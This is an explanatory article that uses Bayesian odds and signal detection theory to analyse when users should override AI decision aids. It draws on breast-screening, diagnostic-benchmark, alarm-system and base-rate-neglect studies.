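# When to override an AI aid: Bayesian and signal-detection analysis

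## The override decision and the terms needed to analyse it

An AI aid gives a recommendation that its user may accept or reject. Radiologists use such aids to look for tumours, and banks use them to judge loan applications. When the user's own judgement of a case differs from the recommendation, the user can follow the aid or override it by deciding against the recommendation. The better choice depends on how likely the aid is to be wrong in that case and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, helps to identify the better choice. So does signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

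Breast screening is an unusually well-recorded example of the override decision. In the British national programme, two people read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI tool from Google, using old mammograms of 45,602 women whose later health was on record. When the human reader saw nothing wrong but the tool drew a box around a patch of tissue and recommended recall, two readers looked at the scan again together, with the box in view, and chose either to recall the woman or to override the tool.

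These pairs dealt with 3,124 cases in which the tool had recommended recall for a woman without cancer, and they overrode it in 2,307 of them. They also overrode it for 93 women who did turn out to have cancer. Of those 2,400 overrides, then, 96% were right. (One of the two screening centres sent every recall to a pair, so some of the overrides went against the first reader as well as the tool.)

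### Four outcomes

The user either follows or overrides, and the aid is either right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows** | correct acceptance | overreliance |
| **The user overrides** | underreliance | correct override |

In the screening study, the readers correctly overrode the tool for 2,307 healthy women, whom they did not recall. They recalled the other 817 healthy women, as the tool had recommended, and these cases count as overreliance. The 93 cancers count as underreliance.

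*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions in much the same way, but adds that the final decision is no evidence about reliance if the user's first judgement already matches the recommendation, because the user might well have decided the same without the aid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds this restriction into its definition of a person's level of reliance, which is the share of disagreements in which that person goes with the AI.

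In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer. With more options, a user can replace the aid's wrong answer with another wrong one, as in the image task with 1,000 possible labels that Fok and Weld (2023) imagine in *In Search of Verifiability*. Most of the mathematics of overriding deals with the simpler yes-or-no case.

### What the user could have known

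The table sorts decisions by their outcomes, which the user does not know when deciding. Of the 93 cancers in the British study, 80 were found only later, either through symptoms between screenings or at the next screening three years on. Experts had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases the tool had not marked the cancer, so readers who inspected the box and found nothing there had inspected it correctly. In another 24 the tool had marked only the cancer, and those overrides are harder to excuse. Even so, more than nine in ten of the scans that reached the pairs came from women without cancer.

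Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, faced the same difficulty in Germany. The radiologist read each scan alone first, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist had found nothing and the AI system rated the scan highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. At publication nobody knew how many of those rejections were correct, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

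Fok and Weld argue against grading a user's reliance on an aid by its results, which they call "outcome-graded reliance". Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and the aid predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, the loan officer was right to follow the aid in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing in the files distinguished them. Under their alternative, "strategy-graded reliance", the user is right to follow the aid when its expected performance is better than the user's own.

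The expected payoff of each choice depends on what the user knows. A user who knows only the two track records will always side with whichever party has the better one, and so can never do better than that party. Details of the case can help. In Fok and Weld's example, a photographer trusts the camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where it tends to err. Guo and colleagues use the highest possible standard, an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's judgement and the aid's recommendation, weighs them perfectly, and picks whichever judgement has the higher expected payoff. Because they measure in payoffs, their standard also shows how much a user loses on average by overriding a better aid, which is little if the aid is only slightly more likely than the user to be right and a lot if it is far more likely.

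Outcomes over many cases still help to show whether a user's override strategy is good. If the user's overrides are wrong more often than right over hundreds of cases, and wrongly overriding the aid is as harmful as wrongly accepting its advice, the strategy was probably bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews several measures based on counts of this kind.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

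The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

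Suppose the aid errs on 10% of scans, and let the claim be "the aid is wrong about this scan". Before the user looks at anything, the odds of the claim are 1 to 9. The user then notices that the image is blurred. In past records, 30% of the scans the aid got wrong were blurred, compared with 10% of those it got right, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

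Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 scans, the aid gets 100 wrong, 30 of them blurred, and 900 right, 90 of them blurred. The aid is therefore wrong on 30 of the 120 blurred scans. Blur is a real warning sign, but it is a poor reason on its own to override the aid, which is still right on three out of four blurred scans.

A further clue multiplies the odds again, so another likelihood ratio of 3 would bring them to 9 to 9, an even chance. This works only if the clues are independent of each other, both among the scans the aid gets right and among those it gets wrong. If two clues are really the same clue, multiplying by both counts the same evidence twice.

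### Signals, noise and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes a judge, human or machine, who must decide whether a signal is present, such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in a suitcase. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model, in which one number, the strength of the evidence, summarises everything the judge picks up about a case. That number varies both among cases with a signal and among cases without one, because some tumours are faint and some healthy tissue looks alarming.

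On a graph where strength of evidence increases from left to right, the cases without a signal form a bell curve. The cases with a signal form another bell curve of the same width, further to the right. Where the two overlap, the same strength of evidence can come from either kind of case, so no judge can avoid errors there.

The judge deals with this by setting a criterion, a point on the horizontal axis, and saying "signal" whenever the evidence is stronger than that. The hit rate is the share of real signals that fall to the right of the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that do. A judge who moves the criterion to the left catches more signals but also raises more false alarms, and moving it to the right does the opposite. Neither move makes the judge better at telling signals from noise. That ability depends on how far apart the curves are, which d' ("d prime")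 measures as the distance between their peaks in standard deviations.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to recover d':

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. The formula works because each rate fixes the distance from the criterion to one of the peaks. A hit rate of 84% puts the signal peak one standard deviation to the right of the criterion, and a false-alarm rate of 16% puts the noise peak one standard deviation to the left of it. The peaks are two standard deviations apart, so d' = 1 − (−1) = 2.

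A judge with those rates is unbiased, meaning the criterion lies midway between the peaks, and correctly classifies 84% of signals and 84% of non-signals. For any unbiased judge, each peak is d'/2 standard deviations from the criterion, so accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point d'/2 standard deviations above its mean. If d' = 3, that point is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and accuracy is 93%.

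Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of how good a judge is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this judge with another who has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. With equal numbers of signals and non-signals, the second judge is right only 74% of the time, yet d' is again 2. The two judges differ only in their criterion, which is one standard deviation further to the left for the second judge.

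Real screening figures show the problem more clearly. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the final decisions with the AI tool as second reader had a hit rate of 49.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, which gives a d' of about 1.8. The hit rate looks low because the study counted cancers that surfaced up to 39 months after the scan. Those decisions were right for 96% of the women, but a reader who recalled nobody would have been right for 98%, because only 723 of the 45,602 had cancer.

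In the same picture, the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at a given strength of evidence. At the midpoint the curves are equally high, so the ratio is 1. For a judge with d' = 2, the ratio is about 7.4 one standard deviation to the right of the midpoint. If half of all cases contain a signal, a case with evidence that strong has an 88% chance of containing one. The likelihood ratio at the criterion is called beta, and it measures how convincing the evidence must be before the judge says "signal". The unbiased judge has a beta of 1, and the judge with the 50% false-alarm rate has a beta of about 0.14.

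To make the fewest errors, a judge should set beta equal to the prior odds against a signal. Landy shows that when one kind of error does more harm than the other, the judge should also multiply these odds by the ratio of the harms. For a radiologist, the rarity of cancer raises beta, but the great harm of missing a cancer lowers it.

This analysis assumes that the evidence for signal and non-signal cases follows bell curves of equal width. If signal cases vary more, d' values calculated from single pairs of hit and false-alarm rates are not comparable across criteria. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman recommend asking judges to rate their confidence on a graded scale, which lets an experimenter check the assumption.

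### Origins

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and communications, and Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* cites Second World War radar operators as an early application to human perception. Psychologists, who had treated sensations as noisy measurements since Gustav Fechner in 1860, took it up in the 1950s. By the mid-1980s researchers were also applying it to people who work with machine help. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, considered operators in cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms who check a process after an automatic alarm. They modelled operator and alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors, and found that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a model, proposed by Robinson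 and Sorkin in 1985, in which the user's criterion shifts with the aid's output.

### An aid at 90% and a user at 80%

Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases and a user working alone is right in 80%. The simplest version of this example assumes that half of the cases contain a signal, neither the aid nor the user is biased, their errors are independent, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. All of these assumptions fail in real settings, often several at once.

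| | Aid | User |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| d' | 2.56 | 1.68 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "signal" verdict | 9 | 4 |

The last row is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It applies when only the verdict is known, not the strength of the evidence behind it.

Over 1,000 cases, a user who always follows this aid gets 900 right, and one who ignores it gets 800. Overriding therefore helps only if it brings the total above 900. Each correct override adds one to the total and each mistaken override subtracts one. A user who overrides 50 times and is right in 30 of them finishes with 910. If only 20 of the 50 are right, the total is 890, which is worse than never overriding.

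## What a disagreement says about which of the two is wrong

When a user and an aid give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. How likely it is to be the aid depends on how accurate each of them is. Over 1,000 cases, the aid in the running example gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If its errors are independent of the user's, the user is right in 80% of each group:

| | User right | User wrong | Total |
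|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **Aid wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two disagree in 260 cases (180 + 80), which is 26% of the total. The aid is wrong in 80 of those, or 31%. For any aid accuracy a and user accuracy h, the same calculation is

P(aid wrong, given disagreement) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

The numerator is the share of all cases in which the user is right and the aid is wrong. The denominator adds the share in which the aid is right and the user is wrong. The result averages over disagreements in which the aid reports a signal and those in which it reports none. If signals are rare, the odds that the user is right differ greatly between these two kinds.

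The formula is simpler in odds form. Before the user judges the case, the odds that the aid is wrong are 1 to 9. The user disagrees with the aid in 80% of the cases it gets wrong and in 20% of those it gets right, so a disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and brings the odds to 4 to 9. In general,

odds that the aid is wrong = [h / (1 − h)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

When the user and the aid disagree, the odds that the aid is wrong are the user's odds of being right divided by the aid's. The next table converts these odds into probabilities.

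| | Aid 70% | Aid 80% | Aid 90% | Aid 95% | Aid 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User 60%** | 39% | 27% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| **User 70%** | 50% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| **User 80%** | 63% | 50% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| **User 90%** | 79% | 69% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| **User 95%** | 89% | 83% | 68% | 50% | 16% |

The percentage-point gap in accuracy between the aid and the user is a poor guide to how often the aid is wrong when they disagree. If the aid is 80% accurate and the user 70%, the gap is ten points and the aid is wrong in 37% of their disagreements. If they are 99% and 95% accurate, the gap is only four points, but the aid is wrong in 16% of them.

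Whenever the aid is more accurate than the user, it is wrong in less than 50% of their disagreements. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a user who knows only the two averages should never override a more accurate aid. Even occasional overrides lower accuracy. For example, a user might override the aid in 31% of disagreements because it is wrong in 31% of them, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Of those 80 overrides, about 25 would be right and 55 wrong, leaving about 870 correct answers instead of 900.

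To justify an override, the user needs more evidence about the case. The odds that the aid is wrong start at 4 to 9, so the evidence must be more than 2.25 times as common in disagreements where the aid is wrong as in those where it is right. Blur was three times as common among the scans the aid got wrong as among those it got right, so it raises the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. Blur and disagreement together therefore justify an override, though neither does alone. This assumes that the user reads blurred scans as well as sharp ones. The aid is right on 75% of blurred scans, so a user who is right less often on those scans should still follow it.

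*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) reaches the same rule from a more general model, in which the user may also want the aid to be wrong, either to look superior or to share the blame. As the two possible answers become equally common and the rivalry weakens, the best strategy is to follow whichever party is more accurate. With strong rivalry, it can be rational to override a more accurate aid. Suppose the aid is 90% accurate and the user 80%, and the user values being right along with the aid at 1 and being wrong, alone or not, at −1. This user does better by overriding only if being right alone is worth more than 3.5, and would then get 800 cases right instead of 900.

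### What agreement shows

Of the aid's 100 errors, 80 lead to a disagreement. In the other 20, the user makes the same mistake, so no disagreement alerts the user to the error. The two agree on 740 cases in total, so an answer they share is wrong 2.7% of the time. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that their errors are independent, because any tendency to make the same mistakes adds to the 20.

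Agreement reassures the user but cannot improve a decision they would have made anyway. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would rely on an AI system if it confirmed their own view. A user who relies on the aid only when it agrees with them will get 800 cases right, the same number as without it.

### More than two possible answers

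With more than two options, the user and the aid can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose there are four options and each party's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones. In a third of the 20 cases that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong answer. In the other 13 or so, they choose different wrong answers, which brings the disagreements to about 273. The aid is wrong in about 93 of these (34%), but the user is right in only 80 (29%), because both are wrong in the other 13 (5%).

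Doubting the aid is therefore not a reason for users to trust their own answer. With four options, the user has to compare their own 29% chance of being right with the aid's 66%. The ratio is still 80 to 180, or 4 to 9, so the more accurate of the two remains more likely to be right however many options there are.

But agreement becomes more convincing with more options, because two independent judges who are both wrong are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. With four options, only about 7 of the 727 agreements are wrong, or 0.9%.

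A third answer may also be better than either party's first choice. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of diagnosis, which averages the probabilities that the clinician and the algorithm each assign to several diseases. Suppose the clinician gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the algorithm gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The averages are 30%, 40% and 30%, so B ranks first although neither party ranked it first. But simple averaging gives both parties equal weight, which is a mistake if one is much more accurate.

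### Current accuracies in medical diagnosis

A physician who must name a disease without a list to choose from has a very large number of options. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks for information about a patient, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

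These cases were simulations built from written records. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, a "gatekeeper" answers each question from the case record and invents a realistic result if the record has none. A "judge" then grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston found a smaller gap. They gave an OpenAI model the records of actual emergency patients and compared its diagnoses with those of two experienced physicians (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55% for physicians.

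The last three columns of this table show what those accuracies imply when a physician and the AI disagree. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that two wrong diagnoses are never the same. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Cases | AI accuracy | Physician accuracy | AI right | Physician right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, simulated | 83% | 36% | 76% | 9% | 16% |
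| Typical emergency, simulated | 80% | 47% | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| Emergency records, Boston | 67% | 55% | 48% | 29% | 24% |

In the Boston row, the AI is wrong in 52% of disagreements, but it is still the better choice because it is right in 48% and the physician in only 29%. In the very hard cases, even a physician who learned that the AI was wrong would have only a 36% chance of having the right diagnosis.

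The assumption about wrong diagnoses matters little to this comparison. If the physician and the aid always gave the same diagnosis when both were wrong, the physician would be right in 10%, 18% and 38% of disagreements, still well short of half. The assumption that they err independently is more doubtful, since a case that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. Shared errors would change the percentages but not which of the two is more likely to be right.

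These percentages come from multiplying averages, not from counting actual disagreements. The averages also hide differences between physicians. Microsoft tested individual doctors, not specialist teams, and a specialist in the disease in question might do much better than 36%. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel comparing the system's assessments of patients with physicians' independent ones, which could show how often each is right when they differ.

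### Contest or inquiry

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise three common proposals for handling a disagreement: that the clinician should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second physician. They argue that all three would settle the disagreement by deciding who has authority, when it ought to make the clinician look again at the case.

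The main example is an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding. Parker has evidence the system doesn't have, and could also settle on a short course of treatment that neither Parker nor the system first proposed.

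Pozzi and colleagues take the case for deferring from two earlier papers. Bjerring and Busch argue that a clinician has an epistemic duty to align with a superior AI system. Grote and Berens argue more cautiously that deferring seems reasonable when experts' opinions went into training and validating the algorithm. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes the question that Grote and Berens start from: "how much weight should the clinician assign to the algorithm's diagnosis?" For a yes-or-no diagnosis with known accuracies, the odds formula gives an aid with 90% accuracy a weight of 9 and a user with 80% accuracy a weight of 4.

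Calculating those weights requires only a track record on similar cases, not knowledge of how the algorithm works. But when two equally experienced physicians disagree, they can explain their reasoning and perhaps find each other's errors, as *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* notes. Their exchange produces evidence about the particular case that could justify departing from the averages, and a clinician cannot have that exchange with an opaque algorithm.

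Pozzi and colleagues also object that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. The results from Boston and Microsoft weaken that objection for diagnosis, although neither shows that patients fare better. A stronger objection is that accuracy is only part of a treatment decision. Parker and the system may agree about the scan and still differ over whether a clot or a bleed is the worse risk for this patient. The formula does not apply to that disagreement, because it works only for questions with a correct answer.

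The case for overruling rests largely on guidelines and laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires that human overseers be able to override high-risk systems. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such provisions do not specify when to do so. Popular opinion strongly favours the physician. Lennartz and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, asked 229 patients whose diagnosis should prevail, and 66.8% chose the physician's and 2.6% the AI's. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 respondents would follow the physician's judgement on treatment over that of a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm. Neither question specified which party was more accurate, and the best policy on a question of fact depends on that. Clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists,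 General Practitioners, and Melanographers* disagreed about the AI's relative expertise, variously likening it to a more expert colleague, a peer and a less expert colleague.

Kempt and Nagel propose sending every diagnostic disagreement to a second physician, an idea Pozzi and colleagues also discuss. Suppose that in the running example the second physician is also right 80% of the time, independently of the other two, and the majority decides. The second physician then sides with the correct party in 208 of the 260 disputed cases, which raises the number of correct diagnoses from 900 to 928. But once the aid's accuracy passes about 94%, it is more likely to be right than two such physicians who both disagree with it, so a second opinion should never change the decision.

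Pozzi and colleagues raise other difficulties with this proposal. A second opinion takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. They also argue that it is unwarranted to scrutinise only disagreements, since a clinician and an AI can agree and both be wrong, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation". This danger is real, but checking only disagreements is justified if errors are independent. A user who follows the aid in the running example is wrong in 31% of disagreements and 2.7% of agreements, so a check on a disputed case is about eleven times as likely to find an error.

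The same arithmetic supports their advice to investigate, but less strongly as the aid becomes more accurate. If the aid is 90% accurate, a further test with a likelihood ratio above 2.25 can reverse the decision. If the aid is 99% accurate, the ratio would have to be about 25, and few tests are that informative. If there is no time for a test, the clinician still has to choose, and on a question of fact the more accurate of the two is the better default.

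## How the base rate changes the odds, and how people neglect it

In the running example, the aid is wrong in 31% of disagreements. That figure is an average over cases where only the aid reports a signal and cases where only the user does. If signals are rare, the aid's error rate differs from 31% in both kinds of case.

Suppose that only 1% of cases contain a signal, and that the hit rates (90% for the aid, 80% for the user) and false-alarm rates (10% and 20%) stay the same. Among 10,000 cases there are then 100 signals and 9,900 non-signals. If errors are independent, they divide up like this:

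| | Signal present | No signal | Chance that a signal is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both report a signal** | 72 | 198 | 27% |
| **Only the aid reports one** | 18 | 792 | 2.2% |
| **Only the user reports one** | 8 | 1,782 | 0.4% |
| **Neither reports one** | 2 | 7,128 | 0.03% |

The aid raises 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so its positive predictive value is only 8%. When the aid and the user disagree, the aid is wrong 98% of the time if it raises an alarm and the user sees nothing, but only 0.4% of the time if it is silent and the user sees something. Across all 2,600 disagreements, the aid is wrong in 800, or 31%, as before.

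The odds of a signal start at 1 to 99. The aid's alarm multiplies them by 9, and the user's failure to see anything divides them by 4, which leaves 1 to 44. The odds more than double because the aid is more accurate than the user, but they started so low that a signal is still very unlikely.

The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Base rate | An alarm is right | Aid wrong when only it reports a signal | Aid wrong when only the user reports one |
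|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 31% | 31% |
| 30% | 79% | 51% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| 1% | 8% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.8% | 0.04% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, following the more accurate party is therefore the best rule for this user only when the base rate is between 31% and 69%. Below 31%, the user should override any alarm they cannot confirm. Above 69%, they should override the aid whenever it gives no alarm but they see a signal themselves. In the British screening study, only 1.6% of the women had cancer, which helps explain why 96% of the readers' overrides were right.

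As in the British study, a judge who never reported a signal would be more accurate than the aid. That policy gets 9,900 of the 10,000 cases right but finds none of the 100 signals. Following the aid gets 9,000 right, and reporting a signal only when both the judge and the aid detect one gets 9,774 right.

### Alarms that are usually false

Better technology raises the predictive value of an alarm less than one might expect. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) imagine an airport scanner that recognises 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, 16% of alarms are right. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued that car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even if the system has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

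Machine-learning aids have the same difficulty. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms meant to predict when patients' symptoms would get worse during cancer treatment. Nausea worsened in 9.2% of cases, and an alarm for it was right 28.5% of the time. The alarm roughly quadrupled the odds that nausea would worsen, but more than two in three alarms were still false.

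A designer can make alarms more trustworthy by raising the criterion, but the system will then miss more cases. In the same simulation, the researchers tried setting the alarm threshold at a predicted risk of 41% for all nine symptoms. Predictive value rose for seven of them. For nausea and anxiety, which worsened least often, the system would have raised no alarms.

Designers of safety systems usually do the opposite and set the criterion very low, so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019). Operators then hear many false alarms, trust the system less, and respond to it more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

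Operators can reasonably respond less to alarms that are usually false. If 8% of alarms are true, treating each one as an emergency is also a mistake. But operators who respond less may also ignore the few true alarms, which sound just like the rest.

The strength of the effect is unsettled. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability, and the researchers suspect that false alarms were the cause. Some earlier driving-simulator studies found less compliance with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found about the same compliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found no evidence that false positives and misses differ in their effect on people's willingness to follow an AI's advice. However, its participants were laypeople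 doing a simulated medical task, and they may not have cared which kind of error they saw.

The kind of false alarm may also matter. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, distinguish random alarms, which make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary ones, which sound in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. Both lower the predictive value, but an unnecessary alarm gives the driver some evidence that the system responds to the road.

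An aid with a low predictive value can still be useful. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, gave people an automated aid in a speeded task in which targets were sometimes rare. The aid improved their d', although they worked less efficiently with it than without it.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

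In the 1% example, an alarm is right 8% of the time and silence is right 99.9% of the time, so a user could sensibly doubt every alarm and never doubt the silence. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is treating silence as a sign that all is well. (This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "overreliance".) Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had pointed to this distinction and shown that people did not make the best use of the warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid.

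Du and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they were given the right statistics about a detector. Sixty participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, simulating control of a drone swarm, while an automatic detector searched photo feeds for a person. They could look at only one display at a time, so checking the photos hurt their steering. A threat appeared in 30% of trials, but no participant was told this base rate. Some were told the detector's predictive values, some its overall accuracy, and some its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of non-signals it correctly passed over).

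| Participants were told | Silences left unchecked, weaker detector | Silences left unchecked, better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% |

When the detectors gave no alarm, the weaker one was right 92% of the time and the better one 97%, so people who knew only the hit and correct-rejection rates did a lot of needless checking. They completed 50 trials with each detector and learned after every trial whether they had been right, but this experience did not make up for the less helpful numbers. What participants were told had no significant effect on compliance. All groups checked most of the weaker detector's alarms, which some participants explained by saying they found the steering boring.

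The best policy is to check every silence or none, depending on how much is lost by checking, so the ideal that Du and colleagues set, leaving 92% or 97% of silences unchecked, is probability matching again. The scores are better evidence. People who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest totals, while those who knew the predictive values did about as well as those who knew only the overall accuracy.

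### How people neglect the base rate

Turning a hit rate into a predictive value requires a base rate, which people often leave out even when they have it. The best-known demonstration concerns mammograms. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram flags 80% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 8 in 107, or about 7%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, in reviewing earlier research, that even physicians often give the hit rate, 80%, instead.

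In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe two ways people can make this kind of mistake. One is to assume that all the possibilities were equally likely to begin with, which gives 89% in the mammogram problem. The other is to confuse the probability of a positive result given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive result, which gives 80%.

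Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that much overreliance on AI comes from the same neglect of the base rate. Users take the aid's reliability as the probability that its recommendation is correct, instead of treating the recommendation as one piece of evidence to combine with what they already knew. In the 1% example, such a user would expect 90% of the alarms to be true when only 8% are. The paper also cites research suggesting that weak evidence makes people less confident in their answer without moving the answer towards the base rate. If so, warning users that the aid is unreliable may make them less confident but no better at overriding it.

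In *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), the same group reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions. They concluded that the biased reasoning behind overreliance may arise case by case rather than from a stable tendency in particular people. If so, it would be hard to solve the problem by picking users who are good at statistics.

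People can accept wrong advice for reasons other than base-rate neglect. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system, and its wrong advice affected their judgements. People would behave the same way if they trusted the system too much or did not bother to think about the case. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the base rate and see whether people accept the advice less often when the base rate makes it less plausible.

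The 2026 paper also suggests that a more accurate AI might worsen overreliance. This is plausible if overreliance means the share of wrong recommendations that users accept, because a user who mistakes a hit rate for a predictive value will doubt a 99% aid even less than a 90% one. But if the false-alarm rate falls to 1% as the hit rate rises to 99%, the aid raises 99 false alarms in 10,000 cases instead of 990, so the user could accept all of them and still make far fewer mistakes than with the 90% aid.

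### An aid that expects a rare disease

An aid can itself have the wrong base rate if the condition was much more common in its training data than among the cases it judges. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by von Felten and colleagues, examined what happens when people use such an aid. The 46 participants, laypeople recruited online, decided whether imaginary patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that did little to distinguish the three. They had read that colds were the most common human disease, that influenza was common, and that dengue was "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

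Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two aids, answering before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. One aid was trained on equal numbers of cases of each of the three diseases, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each aid was right in 30 of its 60.

When participants were wrong at first and the aid was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced aid and 12% with the unbalanced one. When they were right at first and the aid was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced aid and 75% with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced aid's tendency to diagnose one disease and began to disregard its advice, even when it was right.

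The scoring makes this hard to interpret. The cases came from a synthetic collection in which all three diseases were equally common, but participants had read that dengue was very rare. Anyone who took that information seriously would have rejected nearly every dengue recommendation, and the researchers would have counted an error each time the patient had dengue.

Von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants did not neglect dengue's rarity before seeing any advice, because they chose it less often than the common cold, which is a lenient standard. According to the study's regression, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose the common cold, far too often for a disease with six local cases on a continent.

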